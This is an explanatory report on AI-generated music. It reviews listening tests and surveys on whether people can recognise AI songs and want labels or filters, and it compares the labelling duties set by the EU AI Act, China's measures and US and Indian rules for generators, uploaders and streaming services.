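The test shows that very few people could reliably sort these three clips, since anyone who could would have passed. It doesn't show that 97% of people hear no difference, and three rock clips are too few to represent music in general. DW, the German broadcaster, nevertheless wrote that 97% of respondents could not tell AI tracks from human ones and that AI-generated audio is therefore "really convincing".

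### An independent listening test

In a more informative test in the summer of 2025, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues at a Brazilian university played listeners pairs of songs, each with one song from Suno and one by an independent artist (*Echoes of Humanity*, 2025). They took the Suno songs from Reddit and the human songs from a collection gathered in 2019, before Suno existed. Listeners could answer that the first song, the second, both or neither was AI-generated, or that they couldn't decide.

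The results cover 308 people, who each judged four pairs of songs. When the songs were paired at random, those who picked one song as AI-generated were right 53% of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers paired songs that sounded alike, accuracy rose to 66%, and to 75% for the similar pairs with lyrics.

An AI-generated song is easier to tell from a human-made one when the two are similar, because a synthetic voice or a strange mix stands out. If one song is metal and the other is pop, a listener has to separate the signs of AI from all the other differences. The finding is less secure than the percentages suggest, because there were only ten similar pairs, and some may just have been easy. Once the researchers allowed for differences in difficulty between pairs, the evidence for the effect was weak (p ≈ 0.10).

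The percentages also leave out the people who didn't pick one song. Only 57% of the answers named one song as AI-generated, and 60% of those were right:

0.57 × 0.60 ≈ 34% of all answers

If a listener had to judge all four pairs correctly to pass, and each answer had a 34% chance of being right, about 1% of listeners would pass. A press release could then have announced that 99% of people can't recognise AI music, even though these listeners did better than chance. This is a good reason not to give Deezer's 97% figure much weight.

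In Figueiredo and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of correctly identifying AI-generated songs were about 3.5 times as high for people who had played an instrument for more than ten years as for those with less than a year's experience, and 2.4 times as high for people who already knew about AI music services as for those who didn't. Older listeners did worse. Listeners who explained their choices mostly wrote about the voice and the lyrics, and those who focused on vocals and technical details were more often right.

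The sample was not typical of the public. Most participants were volunteers who found the study through the university, and the researchers kept only those who recognised the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in a final check. Participants also knew that at least some of the music might be AI-generated, and spent about three minutes on each pair. Someone half-listening to a playlist while cooking would surely notice less. The Suno songs date from February 2025 or earlier, and Suno has since released several new versions, so the task has probably become harder.

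In the Nordic countries, 31% of people believe they can usually tell AI-generated music from human-made music. Some of them, particularly the musicians, may be right, but most people would need a label to tell the difference.

### AI songs in people's playlists

The 2026 survey found that 74% of streaming users don't think they have fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Deezer contrasts this with its new users in October, nearly 57% of whom already had at least one such track. Lanternier calls this "a significant gap" between what listeners think is in their playlists and what is there.

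The two figures describe different groups. The 74% are survey participants in eight countries, and the 57% are people who had just moved to Deezer from another service. If the 57% applied to the survey participants as well, at least

74% + 57% − 100% = 31%

of them would be wrong about their playlists. But new Deezer users may well be unusual. People who find AI songs in their libraries with Deezer's free scanner may be more likely to move to Deezer. If fewer than 26% of streaming users in general had an AI track, all of the 74% could be right.

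It also takes very little AI music to reach 57%. Suppose that each new user brought 1,000 songs, and that AI songs were spread evenly among them. For 57% of users to have at least one, only about one song in 1,200 would have to be AI-generated:

1 − (1 − 1/1,200)^1,000 ≈ 57%

Deezer's detector will also have flagged some human-made songs. Deezer claims an error rate below one in 10,000, but even at that rate, a library of 1,000 human-made songs would have up to a 9.5% chance of containing at least one wrongly flagged song. Some of the 57% may therefore have no AI music. The share of all saved songs that are AI-generated would be a much better measure, and Deezer could easily calculate it.

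Listeners may still be poorly informed. In a January 2026 poll of 1,119 US adults (YouGov, 2026), 60% said they had never listened to music created by AI, and only 20% said they were not sure. "Not sure" would have been a safer answer, because little AI music was labeled at the time and people do poorly in listening tests.

### How a label affects enjoyment

Conjointly's *Nearly half of Australians would enjoy a song less* (2026) reports a survey of 1,351 Australian adults. Of these, 46% said they would enjoy a song less if they learned that AI had helped to make it, and 10% said they would enjoy it more. Among those under 30, 52% said they would enjoy it less.

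In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) tested this by giving the same music to different people with different labels. They used 76 instrumental pieces, half generated with Suno and half with Stable Audio, and randomly assigned 178 people to three groups. They told the first group that the music was AI-generated and the second that it came from film soundtracks. They told the third that it was a mixture of human and AI music and asked them to guess which was which. Everyone rated 18 excerpts from 1 to 5.

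| What the listeners were told | Average liking (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The music is AI-generated | 2.88 |
| The music comes from film soundtracks | 3.18 |
| The music is a mixture of human and AI | 2.87 |

A piece scored 0.3 points lower when it was labeled as AI than when it was labeled as a soundtrack. Part of that gap may exist because the soundtrack label raised scores, since "soundtrack" suggests a professional composer and an orchestra.

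When Stammer and colleagues accounted for the listeners' personalities, musical habits and attitudes to AI, the difference shrank to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that attitudes to AI, more than the label, explain how much people liked the music. People with a positive view of AI gave higher ratings regardless of the label.

But attitudes can't easily explain a difference between groups that the researchers formed at random and found to be similar. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.43, so the label may have almost no effect or may lower ratings by nearly half a point. With about 60 people in each group, the experiment was too small to give a more precise estimate. The generator mattered more. Listeners rated Suno's pieces 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's, so a good song with an AI label may still get higher ratings than a dull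 one without it.

The third group, the most relevant to streaming services, was told only that some of the music might be AI-generated, and liked it no more than the group told that all of it was. If suspicion alone has this effect on streaming listeners, unlabelled AI songs may make them enjoy human-made songs less too, and reliable labels would help human musicians. The experiment can't confirm this because every piece in it was AI-generated, and trying to spot the AI may itself have distracted listeners.

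Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether the label matters. Stammer and colleagues report that two found no consistent bias against music that listeners believed an AI had composed. A third, by Shank and colleagues, found this bias for classical music but not for electronic music, perhaps because people expect electronic music to sound artificial. In a fourth, by Ansani and colleagues, listeners liked the same piano performance more when they believed a person was playing. Together with the March 2026 study of labelled music that Music Business Worldwide cited, these results suggest that an AI label often lowers enjoyment a little, though not for every kind of music.

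People who like a song until they learn where it came from aren't necessarily prejudiced. Some of Stammer and colleagues' participants objected to AI-generated music for reasons unrelated to the sound, such as the use of musicians' work for training without their consent, or the loss of work for artists. Similarly, a shopper who can't taste whether coffee is fair trade may still want to know. Another participant cared only about the sound: "If it sounds good then I don't mind if it was artificially generated". A label serves both kinds of listener, because those who don't mind can ignore it.

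### Demand for labels and demand for filters

The case for labels is stronger than the case for an exclusion toggle. Roughly four in five people say they want labels, across surveys with different sponsors and methods, and listening tests suggest that most people can't identify AI-generated songs without them. The evidence doesn't favour any particular label design, and people who want a label on all music that involves AI may change their minds when they see it on songs that a human band recorded and AI only mixed.

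The Nordic figure of 74% is the better guide to how many people want the option to filter out AI-generated songs, and Deezer's 41% to how many would use it. An optional switch doesn't need majority support, so 41% is plenty to justify Deezer's decision. The same figure would be a weak argument for removing the songs for everyone, as Tidal is about to do, because 61% of streaming users say they would try AI-generated music at least once.

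Actual use of a filter may be much lower than 41%. People often tell surveys that they would do things they never end up doing. AI music also makes up so few streams on most services that many listeners may rarely be annoyed enough to look for a filter. Some people even buy AI music. DW notes that "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, reached number one on a Billboard chart of country downloads in November 2025. It is unclear how many of the buyers knew that the song was AI-generated.

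These studies all rely on what people say or on ratings in an experiment. None recorded whether subscribers skip a song when they see an AI label, or cancel a subscription because of AI music. The services could measure this. YouTube, for example, could compare how often people skipped the same songs before and after the labels appeared on 14 October. Tidal already has a filter, but it doesn't seem to have published how many listeners use it. Once Deezer's switch is available, the share of users who turn it on and leave it on will be better evidence of demand than either of its surveys.

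## What the law requires: the European Union and China

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor China's labelling rules required Deezer to offer a toggle or YouTube Music to label songs. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required companies that provide music generators to mark their output, but only in a form that software can read. China's rules also make platforms that distribute AI-generated content responsible for labelling it.

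### Article 50 of the AI Act

Two rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act matter for music. Under Article 50(2), companies that offer a generative system under their own name ("providers") must mark its output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Under Article 50(4), people and companies that use such a system for more than private purposes ("deployers") must disclose any deepfakes they make with it.

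Both rules took effect on 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave providers until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market, according to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, but deployers got no extra time.

The provider's mark on a song can be inaudible, so listeners learn nothing from it unless a streaming service reads it and shows them a notice. The music trade site Hypebot therefore overstated the change for songs when it headlined its article on the August date *The Era of Unlabeled AI Content in Europe Is Ending* (2026).

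The marking rule covers a lot of music. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explicitly mention songs and instrumental music. The guidelines aren't binding, but national authorities will probably follow them until the EU's Court of Justice rules. Content that mixes human and AI-generated material also counts. If Sarah Chen, the invented songwriter of "Midnight Run", adds an AI vocal to her own production, the company whose model generated the vocal has to mark it, though YouTube might not consider the song "primarily" AI-generated. The guidelines exempt standard editing such as noise reduction and equalisation, so most AI mixing probably needs no mark.

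A provider must also offer a way to detect its marks. The Commission wants detection tools to follow public industry standards. Until such standards exist, a provider may use its own tool if it works with other providers' tools. Deezer or YouTube could then check a song for marks from many generators without having to judge from the music itself whether AI made it. The marks should survive ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks, as far as is technically feasible.

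The marking requirement will not help much with older music, because songs generated before 2 August need no mark. These include nearly all of the 42 million AI-generated tracks that Deezer counted between January 2025 and August 2026.

### What the code of practice says about audio

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published a code of practice written by independent experts. According to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signing is voluntary and adds no legal duties, but it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with Article 50.

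Providers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to combine digitally signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The watermarks that Suno promised in August would meet the watermarking requirement but not the metadata one.

About 190 organisations had signed the EU AI Act Code of Practice by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Google is one of them, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, connected the company's decision to sign with its work on C2PA and its SynthID watermark.

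The code's second part says deployers should use an icon or similar label where people can see one and a spoken notice where they can't, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. An icon would normally be enough in a streaming app, but a smart speaker usually has no screen, and a spoken notice before every track would soon be annoying. The code has a milder rule for art. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explains that the disclosure must not hamper people's enjoyment of the work.

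The law firm Philip Lee lists "Fully AI-composed music or art" as an example of what the EU's "fully AI-generated" icon is for. But the duty to disclose applies only to deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest, so not every AI song needs the icon.

### Whether a song that imitates nobody is a deepfake

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A song with a cloned version of a famous singer's voice fits this definition. The slow country song about a closed factory, made with Suno, is harder to classify because its singer resembles nobody in particular. The definition, read literally, doesn't cover that song, so the uploader doesn't have to disclose that AI made it.

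The Commission reads "existing" more broadly, to cover any simulated person who could plausibly exist, and it counts voice and performances as part of a person's likeness. The uploader doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. A realistic synthetic singer could therefore be a deepfake if listeners would take her for a real person, and The Velvet Sundown would probably have qualified.

A court might reject this interpretation, since "existing person" does not ordinarily mean a person who could exist. The Commission's only example of a musical deepfake is also narrower, covering AI-generated music that resembles the individual style of existing artists. If the Commission thought that every song with a realistic AI voice was a deepfake, it could have chosen a simpler example. The Commission also says that AI voices for fictional characters in audiobooks and games are not deepfakes if nobody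 is deceived about who is speaking.

Whether the country song needs disclosure probably depends on how the uploader presents it. The case for disclosure is fairly strong if the artist page shows a woman with a guitar and a life story, much weaker if it shows a cartoon cat, and weaker still for an instrumental. Spotify's AI Persona badge makes a similar distinction.

Based on the Commission's example, an AI-generated guitar piece in the style of a living guitarist might need disclosure even though it has no vocals. A song with a synthetic voice might not need disclosure if the voice doesn't resemble any real singer's.

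If a song is a deepfake, the uploader can use the milder rule for art but must still make the disclosure clear. The Commission says information hidden under layers of menus does not meet this requirement. A label on the player page, like YouTube Music's, would probably be enough, but an AI label that listeners find only by opening a song's credits might not be.

### Who has to do what in the EU

Suno provides the system that made the country song, so it has to mark the file. The rule applies to any provider that offers its system in the EU, including American companies such as Suno.

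The person who made the song is a deployer only if they act professionally. The Commission counts any activity that brings regular economic benefit as professional, so someone who collects royalties every month has to disclose a deepfake, but a hobbyist who releases one song for friends does not.

The distributor and the streaming service only pass the song on. The European Commission says that such platforms are not deployers and are not liable under the AI Act, but it strongly encourages them to preserve the marks and help people recognise AI-generated content. Adding a label does not make a platform a deployer, so Deezer's tags don't bring it new duties under the Act.

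Google has to mark the songs that Lyria produces because it provides that generator. This duty doesn't require YouTube Music to label songs from Suno.

YouTube also has duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission has designated it a very large platform, so it must assess and reduce risks such as election disinformation. The law lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to reduce these risks, but YouTube can choose other measures, and an ordinary AI-generated song is unlikely to pose a risk to an election.

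Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is whichever is lower. An uploader who runs a small business with a turnover of €5,000 would therefore face a maximum fine of

€5,000 × 3% = €150

Even someone earning $2.4 million a year, as Michael Smith did from his streaming fraud, would risk a fine of only about $72,000. The fines may make Suno more careful, but they will do little to deter people who upload songs in bulk.

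### China's labelling measures

China's measures took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a mandatory technical standard. According to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, the measures require explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are data inside the file. The implicit labels include a content ID and the name of the service that generated the file.

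China's labeling rules cover audio as well as text, images and video. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) explains that an explicit label can be text, a spoken notice or a rhythm. A generator could therefore label a song with a short pattern of sounds, which would be less intrusive than a voice.

The company that runs the generator must put an implicit label in every file. It must add an explicit label if the content could mislead or confuse the public, a test that also appeared in China's 2022 rules on synthetic media, according to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. A company could argue that an instrumental confuses nobody, but that argument would be harder to make for a song with a realistic singer.

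Loeb & Loeb note that if the company lets people download the song, the file must also contain the explicit label. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* mentions an exception for users who ask for a file without the label.

In China, people who upload AI-generated content to a platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Unlike the EU's disclosure rule, this duty applies whether or not the song is a deepfake.

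The platform then has to deal with three situations under Article 6 of the measures:

- If the file's metadata contains an implicit label, the platform tells users that the content is AI-generated.
- If there is no such label but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform tells users that the content may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds other signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected.

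A platform can use the third notice to say that it isn't sure whether a song is AI-generated. The notice resembles Spotify's "Likely AI Persona" badge and would suit detectors, which give a score rather than proof.

It is less clear how hard a platform has to look for these signs. According to Inside Privacy, platforms must have mechanisms to detect AI-generated content. But Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports that an official at China's internet regulator said detection is not mandatory, and that the system relies on both users declaring AI content and platforms identifying it. The official gave cost as one reason. The two accounts can both be right if platforms have to check the metadata but don't have to analyse the sound of every song the way Deezer does.

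That leaves a gap for uploaders who remove the metadata and declare nothing. They would be breaking Chinese law, which prohibits tampering with the labels, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). But a platform that checks only metadata probably won't notice. Article 50 contains no ban on tampering.

Caixin Global reported in September 2025 that large platforms, including Douyin and Xiaohongshu, had introduced measures to comply. The regulator's official has also said labelling expanded quickly. Neither statement shows what share of AI songs in China has a label.

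### The same song under both laws

Suppose the maker of the country song earns regular royalties and releases it in the EU and China, and the generator operates legally in both.

| Who | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Adds a machine-readable mark and makes detection possible | Adds an implicit label, and an explicit one if the song could mislead people |
| Uploader | Discloses the use of AI if the song is a deepfake | Declares the use of AI |
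| Distributor | Has no labelling duty under the AI Act | Probably has to pass on the declaration |
| Streaming service | Has no labelling duty under the AI Act | Checks the file's metadata and shows listeners a notice |

The entry for Chinese distributors is uncertain because the measures distinguish mainly between generators, users and platforms, and a distributor does not clearly fit any of these categories.

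In the EU, everyone involved could obey Article 50 without listeners ever learning that the singer is synthetic. Suno could add an inaudible watermark, the uploader could reasonably decide that the song isn't a deepfake, and the streaming service could ignore the watermark. In China, the service would have to show a notice as soon as it found the implicit label.

Neither law requires services to offer a filter like Deezer's, leave AI songs out of recommendations, or stop paying royalties on them.

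### The United States and India

The United States has no comparable federal labelling law for music. California's AI Transparency Act, which is closer to the European rule, requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. In 2025, California moved the start date to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 took effect, and added a requirement that large online platforms tell users about the provenance data they find in content, starting in January 2027. This requirement will probably apply to YouTube, but a subscription music service may fall outside the law's definition of a platform.

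India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require large social media platforms to ask uploaders whether their content is AI-generated, check the answers and label AI-generated content. The rules are aimed at content that seems real and portrays a person or an event, so, as in the EU, it is doubtful whether they cover a song that imitates nobody.

### What Deezer and YouTube said about their reasons

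Neither Deezer nor YouTube is reported to have cited a law as the reason for its October measure. Deezer gives user demand as its main reason. Google cited the AI Act when it signed the code in July, but that statement was about marking AI-generated content and did not announce labels for YouTube Music.

The law may still have influenced YouTube and Deezer. YouTube's labels came ten weeks after Article 50 took effect, and a company that expects stricter rules may prefer to build its labelling system early. This is only an inference from the timing, and it is weaker for Deezer, which began tagging albums 14 months before Article 50 applied.

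China's rules are an unlikely explanation for either measure, because YouTube is blocked in mainland China and Deezer does not offer its service there.
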